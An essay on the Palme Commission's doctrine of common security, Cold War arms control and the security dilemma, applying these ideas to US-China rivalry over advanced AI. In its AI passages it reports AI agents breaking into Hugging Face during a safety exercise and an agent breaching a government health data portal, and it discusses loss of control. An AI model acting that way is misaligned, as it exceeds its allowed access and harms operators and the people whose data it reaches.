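# Common security and Soviet-American cooperation in the Cold War, and what carries over to advanced AI

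## The Soviet-American rivalry and the nuclear danger both sides faced

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union and the alliances they led. It began soon after their joint victory over Germany in 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The two governments disagreed about how to run an economy and who should rule in Europe, and later in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Each suspected the other of wanting to destroy it. They armed and funded opposing sides in wars from Korea to Afghanistan, though their own armies never fought each other openly.

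Both sides also came to hold so many nuclear weapons that open war between them would have ruined the winner as well as the loser. So while they continued to compete, the two governments negotiated limits and kept to many of them for years. In 1982 an international commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, proposed a doctrine for this kind of cooperation, called common security.

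### From the Soviet bomb of 1949 to 1991

For four years only the United States had the atomic bomb. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own, in what is now Kazakhstan. President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. American scientists tested a first device in 1952, and Soviet scientists tested thermonuclear designs in 1953 and 1955. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Such missiles could reach the other country in about thirty minutes, while bombers needed hours.

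The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Afterward they set up a hotline, and in 1963 they joined Britain in a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on long-range weapons began in 1969 and led in 1972 to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers. Historians use the term détente, French for relaxation, for the easing of Soviet-American tension that lasted from about 1969 to 1979, when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The early 1980s were tense again. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and two years later he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles. In July 1991 the two countries signed START, a treaty cutting long-range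 forces. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

The two stockpiles grew on quite different schedules.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 300 warheads | about 5 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | about 8,000 |
| 1986 | about 23,000 | more than 40,000 |

*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) shows that the American stockpile peaked in 1967. Washington has declassified its yearly totals for the period, but Moscow has released very little, so the Soviet figures are outside estimates, which differ by thousands for the 1980s. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the world total peaked in 1986 at more than 70,000 warheads, and that states have built over 125,000 since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian.

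### First strikes, second strikes and mutual assured destruction

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A single warning shot at sea would not count, even if it were the first nuclear weapon fired. Second-strike capability means having nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Governments sought it by burying missiles in concrete silos, keeping some bombers ready to take off within minutes and, above all, hiding missiles on submarines. When both sides have this capability, the result is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

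American policy passed through these ideas in roughly that order, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) briefly describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States had more and better weapons and built quickly to lock in its advantage. As the gap narrowed, planners thought harder about what they might gain by using nuclear weapons first, and then about how to make retaliation certain. By their account, much of the American advantage disappeared from the early 1960s, and mutual assured destruction became the basis of policy.

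This needs a qualification, because the table shows that the United States still had nearly four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1967. But it no longer had any good prospect of using them without a ruinous reply. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, asked what American forces must still be able to do after absorbing a Soviet attack. His answers ranged from killing a fifth to a third of the Soviet population and from destroying half to two-thirds of Soviet industry. A few hundred large warheads would be enough for that if they reached their targets. Beyond that point extra warheads added little, and what mattered was how many would survive an attack.

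How many weapons survive a first strike depends on their design as well as their number. As a hypothetical example, suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. If one side fires all its missiles first, it destroys about 800 and has none left, while the other side still has about 200, so striking first puts the attacker at a disadvantage.

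If every missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo, and the chance that a silo escapes both is 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 25. The victim keeps about 40 missiles with 120 warheads. The attacker has fired 667 missiles and keeps 333, with 999 warheads. Neither side has added a missile, yet going first now looks much better than going second, and in a crisis each government knows that the other can do the same calculation. Both superpowers began to deploy multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. Striking first could also make a country's defences more useful, because a shield far too thin to stop 3,000 warheads might be able to stop a good part of the remaining 120.

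120 warheads would still wreck the attacker's largest cities, and the submarines at sea would add to the damage, so no sane planner could count on escaping retaliation. The remaining danger came more from haste and error. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system, and officers had minutes to work out that nothing was coming. The time pressure continued after the Cold War. Kristensen and Norris estimated in 2013 that roughly 1,800 American and Russian warheads were still on missiles ready to launch within 5 to 15 minutes of an order.

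In 1983 a group of American scientists argued that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear attack could cool the northern hemisphere enough to ruin harvests, including the attacker's, even if the victim never fired back. Other scientists disputed how severe this "nuclear winter" would be, and the question is still not fully settled.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is one explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons when they could already destroy each other. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950 for a situation in which what one state does to feel safe makes another feel threatened, leaving both less safe. For example, Washington puts more warheads on its missiles to be sure of penetrating Soviet defences. Moscow sees those warheads as preparation for a first strike, so it builds more too. Washington then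 takes the Soviet build-up as proof that it was right to worry, and the cycle can continue for decades even if neither government wants a war.

The argument assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, and much of the dispute over Cold War policy was about whether that was true. If it is, restraint by one side can calm the other, and agreed limits leave both better off. But if one side is waiting for a chance to expand, the other's restraint gives it that chance. American opponents of arms agreements usually saw the Soviet Union this way, so they could accept every step of the reasoning above and still deny that it applied to the Soviet-American rivalry.

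There is also evidence that the arms race had domestic causes. Norris attributes the growth and variety of the American stockpile to three: rivalry between the branches of the armed forces, the belief that nuclear superiority would bring security, and what he calls a "hyperactive" definition of deterrence. The first had little to do with Soviet actions. The army, navy and air force each wanted their own nuclear weapons and missions, and a Soviet concession would not have ended that competition. Norris writes only about the American side, and the Soviet Union plainly mattered to the other two causes. But if he is right, an agreement with the Soviet Union could remove only part of the pressure to build weapons, because the rest came from within the government that had to keep the agreement.

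### Arms control is not disarmament

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use between states that remain rivals. It is more modest than disarmament, which abolishes weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe its purpose as removing or limiting what creates instability on both sides, and they trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's point that one side's loss in war does not always equal the other's gain. By this standard, a treaty can succeed while leaving thousands of weapons in place if it makes a first strike less tempting or a mistake less likely. A treaty can also increase instability while reducing the number of weapons, for instance by removing those that are hardest to attack.

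Arms control often disappoints people who judge it by the number of warheads. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, before any treaty limited either side's missiles, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for about fourteen years after the agreements of 1972. The freeze agreed that year covered launchers, so both sides could still fit more warheads to each missile, and they did. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads, and have ignored both short-range weapons and those in storage. The INF Treaty comes closest to disarmament because it abolished a class of missile, but it did not require either side to destroy the warheads.

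Confidence-building measures are a looser kind of arrangement. They are notices, exchanges of information or rules of behaviour that make it less likely that one side will misread the other. Because they do not limit weapons, they are easier to agree on, but agreeing to them is also weaker evidence of how far a government will go in cooperating.

Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026.

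### Two ways of seeing the same rival

Soviet and American leaders could describe their situation in two ways. In the adversary frame, the main threat is the rival state, and safety comes from staying ahead of it. In the shared-danger frame, the main threat is a catastrophe that would destroy both rivals, so each needs the other's help to avoid it.

Suppose the Soviet navy builds a submarine that American ships cannot find. If the United States considers only its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the submarine is a loss. If it considers the danger of nuclear war to both countries, the submarine is partly a gain, because Soviet leaders who trust their submarines to survive an attack have less reason to launch their other missiles at the first alarm. The two views can support opposite policies towards the same weapon, and an American president who took both seriously had to decide how much weight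 to give each.

A government recognizes both the rivalry and the shared danger when it keeps competing but accepts limits on itself because it fears a common catastrophe. Speeches about peace are not enough to show this, and neither are proposals that would bind only the rival. Giving up a weapon that the generals had already stopped wanting also proves little. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 reveal less about how rivals behave, because by then Gorbachev was winding down much of the contest.

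In the test ban treaty of 1963, both superpowers gave up atmospheric nuclear tests, which they had used heavily, partly because they feared fallout that drifted across borders. They kept to this limit but continued to compete by testing underground, and each set off more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it. Their motives are hard to establish because the treaty also made it harder for other countries to develop bombs, which suited both governments for their own reasons. Such mixed motives are normal, so it is usually safer to ask whether fear of a shared catastrophe made a difference than whether it was the whole reason.

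Securitization is the process by which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and win acceptance for exceptional measures. Leaders can present either the rival or a catastrophe such as nuclear war as the threat, and their choice is likely to affect which measures the public accepts.

### The same question over advanced AI

The United States and China now compete over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems and their successors, including any that could exceed human ability in most fields. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Three days later President Xi Jinping told President Trump that their countries should guard together against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*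 (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already named "uncontrollable agents" among the dangers on which he wanted the two sides to agree, as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported in September. Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the worry is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Borders would offer little protection against this. The American broadcaster VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concern about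 runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, though, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Accepting a limit that sets a country back in the race is harder than naming a common danger, and it remains unclear whether either government will do so.

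## The Palme Commission's doctrine of common security

By the autumn of 1980 détente was over. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, the US Senate had not ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow had almost stopped negotiating. That September, politicians from both blocs and from neutral and developing countries met in Vienna to work out which steps the rivals might still agree on. They formed the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, which most people called the Palme Commission after its chairman, Olof Palme. On 25 April 1982 the commission adopted a report, *Common Security*, which set out principles and measures based on the idea of shared danger.

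### How people from both blocs agreed on a text

Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, suggested the commission. He had just chaired a similar one on world development, with Palme as a member, and wanted the work to continue. Palme had time for it because he had failed to return as Sweden's prime minister in 1979. He fell short by 4,202 votes, according to his press secretary, Hans Dahlgren, in *Egon Bahr und die Idee der Gemeinsamen Sicherheit*.

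The American member was Cyrus Vance, President Carter's former secretary of state. The Soviet member was Georgi Arbatov, an expert on the United States who sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee. David Owen had been British foreign secretary, and Józef Cyrankiewicz had been prime minister of Poland. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, had designed his country's opening to the East with Brandt. Other members came from Nigeria, Tanzania, Mexico, Norway and the Netherlands. Sources differ on the total number of members. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*, a 1982 news report, gives 17, and the Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022) gives 14.

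All the commissioners took part in a personal capacity. This made agreement easier but less significant, since nobody's signature committed a government to anything. Vance was out of office and could sign what he liked. Arbatov was probably less free, because a sitting Central Committee member could hardly sign a text that his leaders rejected.

*Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982), Palme's speech presenting the report to the UN General Assembly that June, describes how the commission worked. Its members looked for what they had in common instead of trying to settle who was to blame for the arms race. They then looked for measures that governments could carry out within two years, or five for the harder ones, without giving up any basic conviction. They also spent a good deal of time on the effects of nuclear war. They questioned doctors and military experts from East and West, and in Hiroshima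 they heard four survivors of the atomic bombings.

Bahr introduced the central idea in one of 42 background papers. In *Egon Bahr, (common security idea) 1994*, a telephone interview (Spencer, 1994), he recalled that Palme had asked him at the end of 1980 to think about rules for security in the nuclear age. His answer surprised him so much that he left the paper on his desk for two months. He then reread it, found no mistake, and gave it to the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who found none either. The commission accepted it unanimously after what Bahr called a long and controversial debate.

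### The argument and the six principles

The commission concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war. It also rejected the idea that such a war could be kept limited. It wrote that believing this requires assuming that leaders will stay rational under extreme pressure, command systems will keep working, soldiers will keep obeying and society will hold together amid unprecedented destruction.

Palme then argued that no state can defend itself effectively against a nuclear attack, and that acquiring more warheads does not change that. A state's survival therefore depends partly on what its adversary decides, both in a crisis and years earlier, when the adversary chooses which forces to build. A government cannot control those decisions by arming itself, so it has to reach some understanding with the people who make them. "They can survive only together," Palme said of political and ideological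 opponents.

Bahr made the same point more starkly, arguing that if both sides live or die together, the potential enemy becomes a partner in your security. He thought this went against all historical experience, because countries had previously become secure by winning their wars.

Palme reasoned that if superiority brings no security, governments should aim for parity, or rough equality. The Soviet Union was ahead in some weapons and the United States in others, so only the two governments could define parity, and only by negotiating. Accepting parity therefore commits a government to talks. Because both sides need those talks, neither should treat them as a reward for the other's good behaviour.

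The weakest step in this argument is the one from the claim that superiority is useless to the case for parity. A government that only wants to be able to retaliate can work out how many surviving warheads it needs, as McNamara did in the 1960s, and does not have to match its rival's arsenal. Parity mattered more for political reasons, because neither side would have signed a treaty that left it visibly behind.

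A better reason to negotiate is that some safe arrangements are risky to adopt alone. In the earlier example of two sides with 1,000 missiles each, both would be safer if every missile carried one warhead instead of three. But if only one side made the change, it would have about 40 warheads left after a first strike rather than 120.

The commission set out six principles:

1. Every nation has a legitimate right to security.
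2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations.
3. Nations must show restraint in their policies.
4. No nation can attain security through military superiority.
5. Common security requires cuts in weapons and limits on their quality.
6. Governments should avoid "linkages" between arms negotiations and political events.

The right to security is demanding because it covers the adversary. An American president who accepted it would have to consider how each new missile looked from Moscow, and a Soviet leader would have to do the same for Soviet tanks facing West Germany. Limits on the quality of weapons were meant to close the gap left by agreements like the 1972 freeze on the number of missile launchers.

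The rule against linkage was the most pointed at the time, because Carter had asked the Senate to put SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The commission thought this was a mistake, since rivals most need limits on their weapons when relations are bad.

### The zone in Central Europe and the other proposals

The commission's most controversial proposal was that both alliances withdraw battlefield nuclear weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells and short-range rockets, from the forward areas of Central Europe. NATO had placed nuclear weapons in Europe to make up for what it saw as its weakness in conventional forces. Those near the border between the blocs were especially dangerous, because an advancing army might overrun them within days and their commanders would want permission to fire early. A limited number of on-site inspections, carried out when one side challenged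 the other, would help verify the withdrawal.

The zone was to be part of an agreement on rough parity in conventional forces, which East and West had been negotiating in Vienna since 1973. Palme complained that people discussing the plan had missed this condition. Some critics thought the zone had little military value. Palme replied that agreeing to it would then carry equally little risk. Others said armies could quickly bring the weapons back. He agreed that they probably could, but still thought the zone would raise the threshold for nuclear use and ease the pressure to fire early.

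His answer about military value is clever, but it can also be used against the zone, because a zone that required little sacrifice might achieve little. The zone's real benefit would have been time, since moving nuclear shells forward takes hours or days, during which leaders could still talk. But the other side might have seen the movement and taken it as preparation for war, so in a severe crisis the zone could have added a new cause for alarm.

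The commission also feared a new chemical arms race. Its report cites an estimate that using chemical weapons in densely populated parts of Europe could kill or injure up to 20 civilians for every soldier. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the commission proposed a zone free of chemical weapons, beginning in Central Europe. States would declare their depots, let inspectors check that the stocks were destroyed, and stop training troops to use the weapons. The commission's report also proposes putting sensitive parts of the nuclear fuel cycle under international management and restricting conventional arms sales region by region.

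| Proposal of 1982 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Removal of medium-range missiles from Europe | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Parity in conventional forces in Europe | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 |
| Sharp cuts in long-range nuclear forces | START, 1991 |
| Worldwide ban on chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
| Ban on all nuclear tests | Treaty of 1996, never in force |
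| Zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons | No treaty, but both sides withdrew many such weapons after parallel pledges in 1991 |
| Ban on anti-satellite weapons | No treaty |

The Olof Palme International Center concludes that governments have mostly not acted on the commission's recommendations, which seems too pessimistic about the decade or so after the report. But the commission did not necessarily bring about the treaties that followed. In November 1981, before the commission finished its work, Reagan had already proposed abolishing medium-range missiles, and negotiators had been discussing a complete test ban on and off since the 1950s.

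### Deterrence, collective security and disarmament

Under deterrence, a government keeps its rival from attacking by threatening unbearable retaliation. The commission wanted common security to replace what it called "the present expedient of deterrence through armaments", but its programme would have left deterrence in place for a long time. Two countries with equal but smaller arsenals can still destroy each other, and the commission did not ask either of them to give up that ability first. Bahr himself relied on deterrence. He recalled telling Gorbachev in the 1980s that the Soviet Union needed no nuclear superiority, because nothing could happen as long as mutual assured destruction held. That is good deterrence theory, but it fits awkwardly with the commission's description of deterrence as very weak protection.

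Some of the people best placed to judge the doctrine took up this tension early, at a conference the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held in September 1983. The resulting book, *Policies for Common Security* (1985), has a part on deterrence, with chapters by Thomas Schelling and Emma Rothschild, among others.

Common security is easily confused with collective security, which GDRC's *Promoting Security* describes as a system in which the members of a group renounce force among themselves and promise to defend any member that is attacked. Collective security depends on a coalition strong enough to stop the attacker. No coalition could have safely stopped either superpower, and each had a veto in the UN Security Council. Common security requires the adversary's cooperation instead, so the superpowers could at least try it even though nobody else could coerce them.

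The commission saw a use for both common security and collective security. For border conflicts in the Third World, it proposed that the Security Council send fact-finding missions, observers and, if necessary, troops before fighting began. Palme called this a first step towards collective security and accepted that it would work only if the permanent members consented.

Palme said plainly that disarmament was the commission's final goal, but he rejected unilateral disarmament and wanted governments to begin with measures they could negotiate soon. For the years it was meant to guide, the doctrine is therefore closer to arms control than to disarmament. It differs from arms control mainly in its justification. A government can accept an arms control treaty simply because the terms are good, while under common security it would also treat the other side's fear as its own problem.

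### A real conflict, and a peace that already held

Americans who thought the Soviet Union was bent on expansion could object that the commission had mistaken a real conflict of aims for a misunderstanding, and that Soviet leaders would exploit any restraint. Events gave this view some support. In December 1981, while the commission was still meeting, Poland's communist government imposed martial law and suppressed the independent trade union Solidarity.

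Bahr's main point was that the two sides shared an interest in survival despite their conflict, which neither he nor Palme denied. Two people fighting in a small boat may have good reasons to fight, but both will drown if it capsizes. Some of the fear was also mistaken. Bahr remembered that Western officials who met Soviet generals at the Vienna talks found that the generals had worries of their own, and that Soviet conventional forces later turned out weaker than Western governments had claimed.

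This is a good reply about nuclear war, but it is much less help in deciding what to do when one side breaks the rules. The commission declared military force an illegitimate way to settle disputes, and Soviet troops were using it in Afghanistan. Yet the commission also told governments not to hold back arms talks in response. Palme reasoned, correctly, that whoever suspends the talks also loses the protection they provide. But this advice leaves a government with few peaceful ways to punish an invader, and an elected government has to explain to voters why it is signing agreements with one. The commission's choice not to discuss guilt made unanimity possible, but it also allowed the members to avoid this problem.

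Defenders of deterrence could also argue that it had worked and did not need replacing. The superpowers had not fought each other since 1945, and Europe had been at peace.

Palme answered that deterrence cannot be made foolproof and that stability based on weapons cannot last indefinitely. The peaceful record is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. If deterrence carried a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would be 0.99^40, or about 67%, so four peaceful decades would be likely even at that level of danger. Over 100 years, the chance would fall to about 37%. Nobody knows the true annual risk, but the false alarm of November 1979 suggests that it was not zero. We cannot tell from the record alone whether the world survived through American restraint, Soviet fear, wise leaders, deterrence or sheer luck, a question Abrams (2001) raises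 in a review of the book *Unarmed Forces*.

Wars continued elsewhere while the superpowers stayed at peace with each other. Palme counted 130 to 140 local wars since 1945, almost all in the Third World, and East-West rivalry had made many of them worse.

None of this shows that common security would have been safer than deterrence. No pair of nuclear rivals had fully tried it, and an arrangement that depends on trust can also fail. The case for adding common security to deterrence, so that fewer accidents and crises test deterrence, is much stronger than the case for replacing deterrence.

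### Whether the doctrine reached Gorbachev

The report had little immediate effect on the governments that mattered most. Barry Blechman, an American expert who worked for the commission, recalls in *Common Security 2022* that arms control groups in the United States welcomed the report, while the media and the political establishment largely did not. Palme returned to office in October 1982 and asked Bahr how to turn the ideas into policy. Sweden's conservative opposition then accused Palme of letting a foreigner influence Swedish foreign policy.

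Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. By the end of 1988 he had accepted intrusive inspections, agreed under the INF Treaty to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States, and announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without waiting for a treaty. Much of this resembled the commission's programme.

Bahr said that during one of the commission's meetings, Arbatov had told him to watch a promising man named Gorbachev. Bahr asked what Gorbachev's job was. When he heard it was agriculture, he decided to forget the name, because a politician with that job would have had no future in West Germany. The two men met a few weeks after Gorbachev took over, and Gorbachev explained common security to Bahr as if he had thought of it himself. Arbatov later told Bahr that he had briefed Gorbachev whenever he came back from the commission. The International Peace Bureau's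 *Common Security* (2022) cites a similar account in Arbatov's memoir. Gorbachev referred to the idea publicly in March 1986, shortly after Palme's assassination.

The men who told this story had an interest in its being true. A little support comes from Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who had not served on the commission and so had less reason to exaggerate its role. Shevardnadze also referred to Palme's importance, according to notes of a conversation with the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). According to the same notes, however, the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope.

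Scholars have argued more broadly that such contacts influenced Soviet policy. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that the standard theories of international politics do not explain why Soviet policy took the new direction it did, and that some of the strategic thinking behind it came from Western liberals. As his title suggests, ideas need people to promote them and a political system open to them. Outsiders found it hard to get a hearing in the Soviet system, but a few men made foreign policy, so an adviser who persuaded one of them could change a great deal. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, follows networks of scientists and doctors such as the Pugwash movement, which had been bringing Soviet and Western experts together since 1957, and concludes that their efforts mattered on the Soviet side. Palme had expected change to come from below. A note from Moscow's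 Institute of Europe quotes his introduction to the 1982 report, where he doubted that disarmament would happen if it had to wait for governments. If Bahr is right, however, the doctrine's greatest success came through a Central Committee member talking to his future boss.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, dispute that new ideas caused the Soviet retreat. They argue that changes in the structure of global production put much more pressure on Soviet foreign policy than scholars had recognized, and that this pressure produced the new ideas. On this view, a leader who must cut his army will find it convenient to believe that a smaller army is safer, and someone else would have supplied the reasoning if Arbatov had not.

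The disagreement depends on what a different Soviet leader would have done with the same failing economy. The economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and Brezhnev and his two successors did not retreat, which suggests that decline alone was not enough. But pressure can build for years before anyone acts on it. Giving up superiority in conventional forces, which Bahr had urged on Gorbachev, also made financial sense, since soldiers and tanks cost more than warheads. Inspections are harder to explain that way because they saved Moscow nothing directly, although the United States would not have signed the treaties without them. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, later returned to whether Moscow had hard-line alternatives, a question that archives can narrow but probably never settle.

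Economic strain seems to explain better why the Soviet Union cut back when it did. The ideas do more to explain the form the cuts took and Gorbachev's confidence that they would not leave his country exposed. Stronger claims are doubtful. Sundström and Lindh, in *Towards a New Agenda for Peace and Common Security*, describe common security as the guiding concept of the later Soviet-American disarmament talks, and Dahlgren hears the commission's language in Reagan's words after his 1986 summit with Gorbachev. But Reagan had already said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought in a radio address on 17 April 1982, eight days before the commission adopted its report.

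Palme told the General Assembly that no country could hope to gain a military advantage by outrunning its rival in a costly arms race. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the West's stronger economies let it sustain a long competition which eventually bankrupted Moscow. Both can be right. The United States outlasted the Soviet Union, but the danger Palme was talking about remained, because in 1992 Russia still had thousands of warheads and could destroy every large American city.

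### The revival of 2022 and the question of AI

Forty years after the report, the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation published a new version, *Common Security 2022*. Russia invaded Ukraine while they were finishing it, and they called the invasion a catastrophic breakdown in common security. They launched the new report on 21 April, less than two months after the war began (Sundström, 2022).

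The new report replaced the six principles with six new ones. They begin with people's right to freedom from fear and want, add the rule of law and trust between peoples, and state that there can be no common security without nuclear disarmament. The new list omits the explicit rules about superiority and linkage. As a result, it is more generous but gives much less guidance to a government facing one particular armed rival. It also carries less political weight. An American and a Soviet member both accepted the 1982 text, whereas the new report includes a note that it does not necessarily reflect the views of all its advisers, who included a Russian and a Chinese scholar.

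AI appears in the last of the new principles, which calls for regulation and international law to cover new military technologies. The Olof Palme International Center and its partners recommend banning autonomous weapons, automated command of nuclear forces and cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. They argue that faster automated systems leave people less time to notice a false alarm, a concern the commission of 1982 would have recognized. They treat AI as something that armies use against each other and do not discuss loss of control, a danger that American and Chinese officials have since begun to raise.

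Peace groups still apply the doctrine mainly to nuclear weapons. The Basel Peace Office's *A Nobel Effort* (2026), for instance, recommends a common security approach to reducing the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine. Xi Jinping made a broadly similar appeal when he told Donald Trump that their countries should guard together against AI's safety risks. But his one sentence at a summit fell far short of the commission's argument, which depended on both sides accepting that neither could win a nuclear war. For AI, each government would have to accept that building the most capable system first might not protect it from losing control of that system. Bahr had an easier starting point because by 1980 each superpower had thousands of warheads aimed at the other and the consequences of firing them were well understood. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can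 act outside their operators' intent, but not that such a failure could destroy two great powers. A government that doubts that danger has less reason to treat its rival's safety as its own.

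## When rivals gain by limiting themselves

The Palme Commission told governments they could be safe only together with their adversaries. Whether that is good advice for a given government depends on what it would gain by pulling ahead, how much it fears a common catastrophe, and what it expects its rival to do. Strategists had worked out much of this logic for nuclear weapons two decades before the commission reported, and researchers have since adapted it to AI.

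### Cooperation between potential enemies

In 1961 Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They argued that arms control rests on a common interest and on "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in military affairs. They wanted arms control to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for.

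In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains why this was a bold claim. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin argued that the two countries had shared interests even in military policy, where most people assumed that conflict was greatest. They also treated arms control as part of a sound defence policy, while others saw it as an alternative.

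The early writers on arms control worried mainly about the temptation to strike first in a crisis. This implies that the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be hard to destroy, but Jervis notes that these writers rarely said so outright.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had earlier used two simple games to ask when such cooperation is likely. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so the only reason to leave is fear that someone else will.

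In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. If they play only once, each should cheat whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but in a single prisoner's dilemma, a player who is reassured that the other will cooperate has more reason to cheat.

Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when the gains from it are larger, when the gains from cheating are smaller, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. He gave most weight to how much harm a state would suffer if it were exploited. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could survive a Soviet lead, while the programme's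 supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Jervis thought the conditions for cooperation were best when being cheated would do a state little harm but a breakdown of cooperation would do it a lot.

Governments sometimes fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider the possibility that neither would.

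Jervis then asked whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. The two answers give four cases.

| | Weapons for attack and defence look different | They look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming others | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly secure |
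| Attack has the advantage | A peaceful state can show its intentions by what it builds, though an aggressor may still attack | Most dangerous case: peaceful and aggressive states build the same things |

Nuclear weapons reversed the usual labels of offensive and defensive. A submarine missile that could hit a city but was too inaccurate to destroy a silo was defensive, because nobody could use it to disarm the other side. A shield over a city could be more threatening, because it worked best after its owner had struck first. Advanced AI looks closer to the bottom right of the table, at least for now. Training a more capable general model looks much the same from outside whether a government wants protection or dominance.

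### An example with a shared catastrophe

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are invented, but their order makes this a prisoner's dilemma, since each state gets more by racing whatever its rival does.

The game can also include a catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by L, whoever causes it. Its probability is q if one side races and p if both do. If its rival shows restraint, a government gets 3 by doing the same and 5 − qL by racing, so restraint is better when qL is more than 2. If the rival races, restraint gives 0 − qL and racing gives 1 − pL, so restraint is better when (p − q)L is more than 1.

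With L at 20, the expected payoffs for one government are:

| Outcome | No catastrophe | q = 0.15, p = 0.18 | q = 0.15, p = 0.25 | q = 0.05, p = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 | −2.6 | −4 | −0.6 |

If q is 0.15 and p is 0.18, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each government does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. A government may think the race is very dangerous and join it anyway, because a racing rival already creates 15 of the 18 percentage points of risk. But it doesn't need much trust to hold back. Restraint has the higher expected payoff as long as the government thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above two in seven, or about 29%.

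If p is 0.25, joining the race adds ten percentage points to the danger, and a government would rather lose than add that much. This is the only case in the table where restraint is best whatever the rival does.

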